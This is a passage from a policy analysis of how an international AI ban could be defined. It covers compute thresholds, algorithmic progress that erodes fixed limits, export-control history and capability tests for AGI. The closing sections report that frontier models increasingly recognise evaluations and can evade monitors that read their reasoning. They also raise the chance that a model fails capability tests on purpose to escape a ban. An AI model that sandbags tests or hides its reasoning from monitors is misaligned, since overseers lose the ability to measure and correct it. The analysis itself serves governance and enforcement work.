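A limit on hardware supports these ceilings. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which MIRI's *Summary* compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, has to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues justify the number partly by how long 16 H100s would take to reach the limits. In 8-bit format, each chip can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they assume a utilisation of 50 percent:

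16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Reaching 10²⁴, the banned level, takes a hundred times as long, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster would need two years.

How long a cluster takes to reach a training limit depends on the number format. The draft rates a cluster's speed by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip that works twice as fast with half the bits gets the same rating. The training limits count operations without adjusting for bits. If engineers learn to train well in 4-bit formats, on chips designed for them, a cluster with the same rating could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in one year instead of two.

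The draft also treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if somebody has networked them to work on a job together. Internet connections outside data centres are generally slower than 25 gigabits per second. A cluster exceeds the limit if either its speed or its memory is greater than that of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. The memory test is meant to make it harder to spread a secret training run over many small sites. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed the limit.

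Enforcement is harder at this size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect that anything below 100 may be quite difficult to find. On the same assumptions as before, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and 100 would take about four months. The two-year figure applies only to people who obey the hardware limit, so the agreement also depends on sales records, informants and inspections to catch those who don't.

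### What other thresholds trigger

Most compute thresholds in existing law trigger scrutiny but don't prohibit anything. In the EU, 10²³ FLOP is one sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings duties such as documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. Its provider may still train it, but has to test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from intruders. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission.

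Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, largely because regulators can examine only a limited number of models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and governments had called for an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. A threshold that depends on how many models regulators can review is weak evidence of where danger begins, so the drafters of a ban can't simply adopt it.

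The same is true of the EU's rule for modified models. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eleven times what MIRI's draft would allow for post-training.

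In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) uses the same number and requires developers above it to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The act counts both integer and floating-point operations, so developers can't avoid the threshold by training with integers. It also counts operations used in later fine-tuning.

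Proposed caps vary widely. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 that would ban AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, suggests caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one, the latter being roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

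| Training FLOP | Where it comes from | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | Inspectors must approve the run |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues | Post-training is banned |
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | The model probably counts as general-purpose |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | All training is banned |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The provider must notify, test and secure |
| 10²⁶ | California | The developer must publish safety information and report incidents |
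| 10²⁷ | Aguirre | All training is banned |

### Whether computing power measures danger

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker's main objection is that computation is an increasingly unreliable predictor of ability, since small models often outperform larger ones. Better data and techniques can improve a model without a larger training run, and Hooker finds no clear scientific justification for a threshold of either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

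Some evidence in Erben and colleagues' own study supports Hooker. In one experiment, extra training on high-quality synthetic data raised a small model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent as much computation as the original training. Another example is one stage of post-training for Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. This stage used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a twentieth of the amount that needs approval under MIRI's draft, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. That gain is modest, but a stage this small could improve a particular dangerous skill much more than it improves the average score.

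Lennart Heim, a co-author of the EU study, and Leonie Koessler had defended the thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They agree that computation is an imperfect proxy for risk, but recommend it as a first filter for deciding, with little effort, which models deserve a closer look. They say it should not determine by itself what developers have to do. Erben and colleagues make a similar point about the AI Act, which lets the Commission designate a dangerous model even if it is below the threshold.

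This is a good answer to Hooker where the law only requires scrutiny. If the filter selects a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests, and if it misses a dangerous one, officials may still find it another way. A ban that stops every run above a ceiling treats the same number as a final decision, which is more than Heim and Koessler's argument supports. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling low because they think setting it too high could be disastrous. They also restrict research, since a ceiling does little to stop a developer who finds a way to build something dangerous with less computation.

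If drafters use computing power, they will probably need more than one measure of it, because the measures that are easiest to take from outside tend to be the least informative about what the chips are doing.

| Measure | How easy to measure | How to game it | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training FLOP | Moderate; needs the model's design or the utilisation | Split runs, relabel experiments, shift work into generating data | Scientists who train large models |
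| FLOP per second | Easy once inspectors find the cluster | Spread chips over several sites | Companies that only run existing models |
| Number of chips | Easy once inspectors find them | Buy fewer, faster chips | Owners of many slow chips |
| Memory | Easy from an inventory | Move data to ordinary memory, at a cost in speed | People who run large existing models |
| Network bandwidth | Easy at the cables | Train with less communication | Supercomputer centres |
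| Energy | Easy from outside, but imprecise | Use efficient chips or hide among other loads | Any large data centre |
| Money | Hard; depends on the accounting | Use subsidised or in-house chips | Expensive but harmless projects |

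## How a fixed compute limit loses its meaning over time

MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP limits the computation used to train a model, but the same amount of computation produces a better model every year. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same amount of training computation, and both are under the ceiling. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

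A fixed compute limit loses its meaning over time mainly because methods and data improve. Developers can also run a finished model for longer on each task, or train its successor on its best answers. Chips keep getting faster too, including those nobody monitors.

### Better methods and data

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If this continues, then after t years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth 3ᵗ × 10²⁴ FLOP of training with the original methods:

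3ᵗ = 100 when t = log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

3⁵ = 243

After 4.2 years, then, a legal run could match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP from the year the treaty began. In just over six years, MIRI's ceiling would be as loose as Aguirre's is now. The lower limits would weaken too. After 4.2 years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would match a run at the original ceiling, and 16 unmonitored H100s could do in a week what would have taken them two years at the start. To keep the same level of assurance, the largest unmonitored cluster would also have to shrink threefold every year, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one during the third.

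Many recent estimates are higher than threefold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the least training computation any model had used to reach a given score on a general index fell. The median across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Its overall forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

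The intervals are wide because companies rarely publish how much computation they use for training, and each trend line is based on a few models. Developers may also tune models to do well on the tests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that published estimates differ by about a factor of ten.

The highest figures measure how much less computation is needed to match what a larger run has already achieved. Some of that reduction comes from distillation. Under a ban, nobody would train larger teacher models, so distillation would stop helping once small models matched the best pre-ban models. But those pre-ban models are already far better than any model that can be trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today.

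### Whether the gains depend on scale

A ban might slow the drift by keeping training runs small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run.

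Extrapolating to a typical large training run of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Most of the gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scales. For very small models, the gain was less than 100-fold. They conclude that limits on computing could substantially slow algorithmic progress, partly because researchers who can't run large experiments may not notice a method that helps only at large scale.

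This helps the drafters of a ban, but less than it seems. MIRI's ceiling is about 77 times higher than the 2023 run in the calculation, which used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a developer working just below the ceiling would keep all the gains the study describes. The extrapolation is also long, since the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports too little data on real models to test whether the rate depends on scale.

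Better data may matter more than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut it by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Patel and Han warn that carefully filtering data may help large models less. Still, anybody can copy a well-filtered data set, and using it adds nothing to the FLOP count.

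| Estimate | Gain per year | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is worth 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 | 10.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Figure used by Scher and colleagues | 3 | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, expectation for catching up | 20 | 1.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average for catching up | 60 | 1.1 |

### Running the finished model for longer

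Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that developers could partly replace training with inference. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and with more steps it can solve harder problems. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference than usual and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. That would be too expensive for everyday use, but somebody who wanted help with one dangerous task might pay for it. Ord doesn't recommend abandoning training thresholds, because the gains from extra inference often level off and the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training.

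Ruiloba Portilla tested this argument on public data during a fellowship at MIRI, in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026). The analysis combined test scores and token counts from the firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It grouped models by training compute and the number of tokens they generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

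On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports that reducing training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference, but these token counts give a factor of about 14 (10^1.16). Anyone trying to get around a limit on training compute would therefore need less extra inference than reported. The increase in inference FLOP may be smaller still, because a smaller model does less arithmetic per token.

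The data suggest that developers can't make this exchange three times over to replace a thousandfold difference in training. Doing so would take roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times more inference, which fits Ord's example. But in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training did better at any given number. A training ceiling therefore still limits what a model can do, although newer models can usually use more tokens before their scores level off.

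Extra inference also helps more on some tasks than on others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b. On the harder of two tests, which covered scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token, but the smaller model gained more on customer-service tasks. If dangerous work resembles the harder test, a ceiling on training compute will restrict it more effectively than the average across tasks suggests.

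The evidence is thin, however. Most of the tests cover science and mathematics, and the training figures for many commercial models are estimates. The groups mix models from different companies and years, so some of the apparent benefit of training may come from better methods. Ruiloba Portilla also didn't study repeated sampling, in which the model makes many attempts and somebody keeps the best, though a determined and well-funded user would probably try that first.

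### Training on the model's own best answers

Ruiloba Portilla worries more about Ord's other argument, which concerns iterated distillation and amplification. In this process, a developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give equally good answers immediately, and then repeats both steps with the new model.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, starting from random play. Ord reports that its final version had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, well above the best human players, who are in the low 3,000s. Without search it still reached 3,055, so training had built much of the benefit of searching into the model. Ord is unsure whether the method would work as well for language models, because it might level off quickly or need larger models at every step.

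No one can tell from public data whether AI companies are running such a loop, but Ruiloba Portilla finds that it is becoming cheaper to run. The price of getting a given score on a general index of tests has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, or 27-fold using a different average that excludes an outlier. Companies also increasingly train small models, which are cheap to use, on very large amounts of data. Prices have fallen partly because of cheaper chips and competition, so the amount of computation needed has probably fallen by less.

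If a ban counts the computation that generates training data, each round of generating data and training on it uses up some of the developer's compute allowance, though each round may take less computation than the last. But a monitor may struggle to find that computation, because generating training data looks much like answering customers, which MIRI's draft allows.

### Faster machines outside the rule

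Converting chips to H100-equivalents accounts for faster hardware, but only for chips that are counted. A ban that covered only a list of data-centre chips would miss gaming cards, which also get faster every year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips, produces a 32-fold gain in ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year. If better methods add a threefold gain each year, then after 3.2 years new uncounted machines could do the equivalent of 100 times as much training as today's.

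In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) expects limits on computing power to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model. Better methods for spreading one training run across many small sites would cause similar problems much earlier.

### What happened to export limits on computers

The United States has long used fixed limits on computing speed to control exports. It required licences to export fast computers to certain countries, because buyers might use them to design weapons or break codes. In 1996, the limit for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia was 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 1999, desktop computers were reaching that speed, and Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as the first personal computer that the government classed as a weapon.

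The government raised the limit five times between July 1999 and January 2002, mainly because ordinary business machines kept reaching it and foreign buyers could get them anyway. By then the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the 1996 figure. MTOPS was also failing as a measure, because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster faster than the machines that needed a licence, as Congress's auditors warned in 2000. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure that counted 64-bit floating-point operations and weighted them by type of processor.

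Limits on AI chips went out of date even faster. Export controls from October 2022 restricted chips only if they exceeded both a speed limit and a limit on how quickly they exchange data with other chips. NVIDIA designed versions for China with slower connections, and a year later the government dropped the connection test and added a limit on speed per unit of chip area. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out a deeper weakness in both export controls and training thresholds, since both rely on progress continuing to come from ever-larger pre-training runs.

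Export officials could raise the limit without much harm because restricting computers that anybody could buy elsewhere achieved little. Under a ban on superintelligence, the limit has to fall as methods improve. But faster hardware would create the same pressure to raise it, because more ordinary businesses would own machines above the limit.

### Ways to keep the limit meaningful

The simplest remedy is a ceiling that falls on a fixed schedule. To match a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 10²² after 4.2 years. A monitor could apply this without further human decisions, but the drafters would have to guess the rate. After three years, the ceiling would be 37 times too loose if they assumed 3 and the true figure was 10, and over 100 times too strict if they assumed 10 and the true figure was 2.1. A fixed schedule also couldn't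 account for sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate. A falling ceiling would also restrict scientists, because a weather model that takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP would be legal in the first year and illegal in the second.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting regulators change the limit quickly, based on capability tests. This would correct bad guesses about where to set the limit, but only after somebody had trained a model more capable than expected.

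Another option is to set the limit relative to the largest models of the day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold for extra scrutiny that is meant to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems. This spares smaller companies but makes little sense for a ban. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a limit that followed them would rise more than 3,000-fold in five years. If the ban worked and the largest runs stopped growing, the limit would stop rising too, and better methods would allow more capable models under it, as with any fixed limit.

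Drafters could account for longer inference by setting a combined compute limit for each system's training and use. Ord suggests closer regulation for models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and for models above perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP if their developers had post-trained them to make heavy use of inference. Ord admits that this would make the threshold less clear. A limit on use itself would be even harder to enforce, because a monitor would need to know which computations belong to one task, and users could divide the task among several accounts.

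A rule that covered inference would also require monitoring far more activity than one that covered only training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways to monitor or control inference and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. None was adequate against a government secretly running a model in breach of the rules. Checking individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy much more than checking training runs does, and people who run models on their own computers can avoid the companies that would do the checking.

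Inspectors could instead use medium-sized runs as an early warning. Scher and colleagues want them to check that approved runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP use only familiar methods, since a new one would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Inspectors could also test the resulting models. If a run of 10²³ FLOP produced scores that used to take 10²⁴, they would know that the same results now took a tenth of the compute, which makes a fixed limit ten times looser. However, inspectors who see the developers' code may learn valuable methods and take them home. The checks would also miss secret runs below 10²² FLOP and methods whose benefits appear only at larger scales.

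All of these measures respond to better methods after somebody has found them, whereas restricting research would slow the drift. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but think the ban can't work without them, and Barnett expects that any pause longer than a few months would need some. The restrictions could do great harm to science. If Patel and Han are right about data, for example, much of the progress would continue under a restriction on algorithms alone, and a broader one might have to cover the filtering of web pages. Restrictions on human researchers would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

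For an automated monitor, lowering the compute ceiling over time and testing medium-sized runs looks most practical, since the tests would show whether the ceiling was falling too slowly. Restricting research would delay the problem for longer, but it is much harder to check automatically.

### What delay does to the starting number

A limit also loses its meaning while governments are still negotiating it. Barnett lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and sorts them by how hard each would be to reverse. Governments could restore trust in chip monitoring after someone found a way to cheat it. Finding chips that have already spread around the world would be difficult, and undoing algorithmic progress would be almost impossible.

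Creating a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. The parameters of the best freely available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few would be enough to run it. Governments would then have to monitor inference on small clusters everywhere, which is much harder than monitoring large training runs.

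Barnett sees no clear sign by which governments could tell they were about to run out of time, and therefore recommends acting early. The first steps would be to track AI chips, keep their production concentrated in a few places and develop ways to monitor their use, none of which requires stopping AI development now. The argument for acting early is strongest if methods improve quickly. Negotiators might take four years to agree on a ceiling meant to allow no more capable AI than 10²⁴ FLOP can train today. If methods became 2.1 times as efficient each year, the ceiling would have to be about 5 × 10²² FLOP, which inspectors might still be able to enforce. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would have to be 10²⁰ FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in under two hours.

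## Defining the ban by what a system can do

A compute ceiling has to keep falling because the same amount of computation produces a better model every year. A capability trigger doesn't need this adjustment. If the law forbids systems that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, it covers a system that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a system that took 10²² FLOP by some new method, and an old model that somebody has given better tools. It doesn't cover weather models, however large they are.

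In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, Hernández prefers a trigger based on capability, arguing that governments are unlikely to halt all advanced AI development, so a ban has to block systems that could seize power while still permitting useful progress. But a monitor can't observe an ability the way it observes a chip's power draw, so someone has to design a test for it.

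### From an ability to a score

Drafters would begin with a list of abilities, such as the precursor traits in the American bill. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* objects that tests for dangerous abilities can't detect dangers nobody has thought of. Aviation engineers know how aircraft fail from decades of records, but advanced AI has no such history. A list that named only hacking and biological weapons would miss a system that could manipulate financial markets. Drafters could add a measure of general ability, on the theory that a system good at nearly everything is probably good at something dangerous that isn't on the list.

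Each ability then needs a test that resembles its real-world use. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on measuring AGI (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), recommends realistic tasks that people value, even if this means giving up tests that are easy to automate. This would make automated monitoring harder, because multiple-choice questions about network security are much easier to mark automatically than an attempted break-in. The test questions would also have to stay secret. Companies now want high scores, but under a ban they would want their models to score just below the limit, and they could train a model to do badly on anything that looked like the test.

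If the ban relies on test scores, its text also has to specify how many attempts a model gets. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of breaking into the test network on each try. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Allowing 50 attempts seems more realistic, because real attackers can usually try again.

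Finally, the drafters have to decide how hard testers must try to draw out the ability. Developers train most public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal shows little about what the model could do without that training. Testers may also get more from a model by giving it software tools, more time, or extra training on similar problems. As with the word "easily" in the American bill, the drafters could set a budget, say $100,000 and 10²¹ FLOP per test. Without a budget, a developer could stop after one weak attempt, and a regulator could keep trying until the model showed the ability.

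### Measures of general ability

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most exact definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They treat intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts and receives observations and rewards, and an environment is anything that supplies them, such as a game of chess that pays a reward for winning. The agent's intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is a weighted sum of its results:

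Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ), which is at most 1, is its expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.

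Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The measure also ranks some familiar cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because the program learns a little in almost every environment and Deep Blue can only play chess.

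Nobody can compute this score, because finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the same environment. Some of the shorter programs may run forever, and no general method can distinguish those from programs that are slow. Researchers can approximate K, but a company near the legal limit would dispute the approximation.

The measure would suit a ban badly even if somebody could compute it. The length of a program depends on the programming language, which the theory represents as a "reference machine". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some reference machines make almost the whole score depend on a single environment. Countries negotiating a ban could therefore change which systems were legal by pushing for a different reference machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet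 the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Describing a bank's computer network would take far more than 100 bits, so the ability to break into every bank in the world would add almost nothing to a system's score.

#### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI" framework instead compares AI with people, using five levels above "No AI". An "Emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the skill in question, so testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of fluent, literate adults. A Competent AGI must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT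 and its rivals at Emerging overall, although these were already Competent at short essays and simple programming.

The framework would help drafters in one respect. It classifies a system by what it could do, whether or not anybody has deployed it, so a developer couldn't avoid the ban by keeping an AGI in the laboratory.

The word "most" is a problem, however. Suppose the official list has 100 tasks. A system at the 51st percentile on 51 of them and useless at the other 49 is a Competent AGI, while a system at the 99th percentile on 49 tasks and the 40th on the other 51 isn't, though it may well be more dangerous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the framework treats every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

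There is also no official list of the standard tasks that Morris and colleagues say will be needed to classify systems unambiguously. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their work, finds that existing tests still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. A system's percentile means little unless a good sample of people has taken the same test.

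#### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The definition is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results and now use to design intelligence tests. It covers ten abilities worth ten points each, and an AGI scores 100.

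| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This definition is much closer to something an inspector could use, because it shows what a system lacks and its items are concrete. In one memory storage task, for example, the model has to summarise the ending of a draft novel that the user showed it the day before. But Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and they expect people to judge the results by hand with the best tests available at the time. That keeps the definition from going out of date but makes it hard to automate.

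The score also measures how closely a system matches human abilities rather than how dangerous it is. Musical judgment is worth one point, so a system that matched people at everything else would score 99 and fall short of AGI. Hacking and weapons design have no points of their own, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialised know-how. A ban that used only this score would permit a system that was extremely good at hacking but had a poor memory.

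#### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre would ban systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until somebody can guarantee that they are secure, according to the website for his essay, Keep the Future Human. Intelligence here means competence at cognitive tasks, generality means a broad and adaptable range, and autonomy means acting independently. A program that predicts protein shapes better than any biologist would be legal because it does nothing else. A general assistant could also be legal if it only answered questions.

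This seems to describe the danger better than a total score does, because a system probably needs all three properties to take control away from people. Drafters would still have to say how much of each counts as high. Autonomy is especially difficult because it depends partly on the surrounding software, which a monitor would miss if it tested the model alone. A model that answers one question and stops has little autonomy, but a short program can turn it into an agent by feeding each answer back to it as the next instruction.

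### Two verdicts on one model

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was tested against the main families of AGI definitions. It passed under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on levels of capability, human psychological tests and how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the details are open to dispute, but the main result is easy to reproduce with a newer model.

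For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, matched or exceeded the work of human professionals on 41.3 percent of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If matching a professional counts as reaching the 50th percentile, Fable 5.2 is Competent on fewer than half of these projects and remains an Emerging AGI. A different list of tasks, with more mathematics and programming, could easily make it a Competent AGI. The best system scored 2.5 percent on the same index in October 2025, so the classification may soon change.

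Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, the result depends mostly on memory. A model's parameters don't change during use, so it can't store new experiences in them. If testers examine the model alone, it gets no points for long-term memory storage and can't score above 90. If they also count notes that the surrounding software saves between conversations, it could gain up to ten points without further training. A ban that used this score would have to define which software belongs to the system. Otherwise, a developer could legally train a 90-point model and leave a customer to add the note-saving software.

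### How quickly scores go out of date

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system learns something new, using unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the private problems, according to Aguilera Briones. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the version then in use.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its ARC-AGI-3 tests in March 2026, it reported that people could solve every environment and that the leading models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, in November, the foundation verified a score of 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra with test software adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard software.

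Suppose a ban had set a limit on this test in March. A limit of 50 percent, more than 50 times the best score at the time, would have looked very cautious, but GPT-6.2 Astra would have exceeded it within eight months. A limit of 90 percent would have banned that model only if it was tested with the adapted software rather than the standard version. A limit of 75 percent on the standard software would have banned Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79 percent according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it had solved everything with the adapted software.

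It is hard to say whether stopping these models would have been a success, because the test contains puzzles and nobody has established what score on it indicates an ability to do harm. A supporter of the ban could still argue that the trigger worked, since it caught a very rapid improvement. The test also can't distinguish a model that scores 100 percent from a much more capable one. The drafters would need harder tests in reserve, and somebody would have to decide what score on a new test was equivalent to the old limit.

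*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using tests only to adjust the compute ceiling, so nobody would have to identify the score at which a system becomes dangerous. The tests would still be imprecise, so the paper calls for a substantial safety margin.

### When to test

Scher and colleagues hope to stop AI development before anyone creates an AGI that can automate AI research, but they concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. Officials therefore can't use a capability trigger to approve or refuse a training run before it begins.

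Testing during the run would reduce the problem. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, and inspectors could test one every time the total computation doubled. A run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP would need one test at the start, six during the run and one at the end. The limit would have to be well below the level the drafters feared, because a model could improve a great deal between tests.

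A checkpoint may also seem less capable than it is. Pre-training alone produces a model that often doesn't follow instructions well, and post-training brings out much of what it has learned. To find out what a checkpoint could do, inspectors would have to post-train it themselves, which takes time and might create the dangerous system they are testing for.

Somebody could copy a checkpoint before inspectors finish testing it, so the ban would have to specify where developers may keep checkpoints, who may access them, and whether developers must delete them or only stop the training run if inspectors find a forbidden ability. The ban would also have to require tests after training, because a finished model can still gain abilities.

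### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves during it as it would elsewhere. The system card (safety report) that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

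*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, makes this more worrying. It found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. An inspector who suspected a model of holding back could once look for evidence in its reasoning, and the institute says other methods can't yet fully replace this. None of these findings shows that a model has deliberately failed a test to avoid a ban, but they mean an inspector would have more trouble noticing if one did.

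A high score could justify stopping a run, but a low score shouldn't by itself permit a run that the compute ceiling forbids. A model that breaks into the test network has that ability, but one that fails may still have it, because it may have had poor tools or too few attempts, or may have failed deliberately.

### What computability theory rules out

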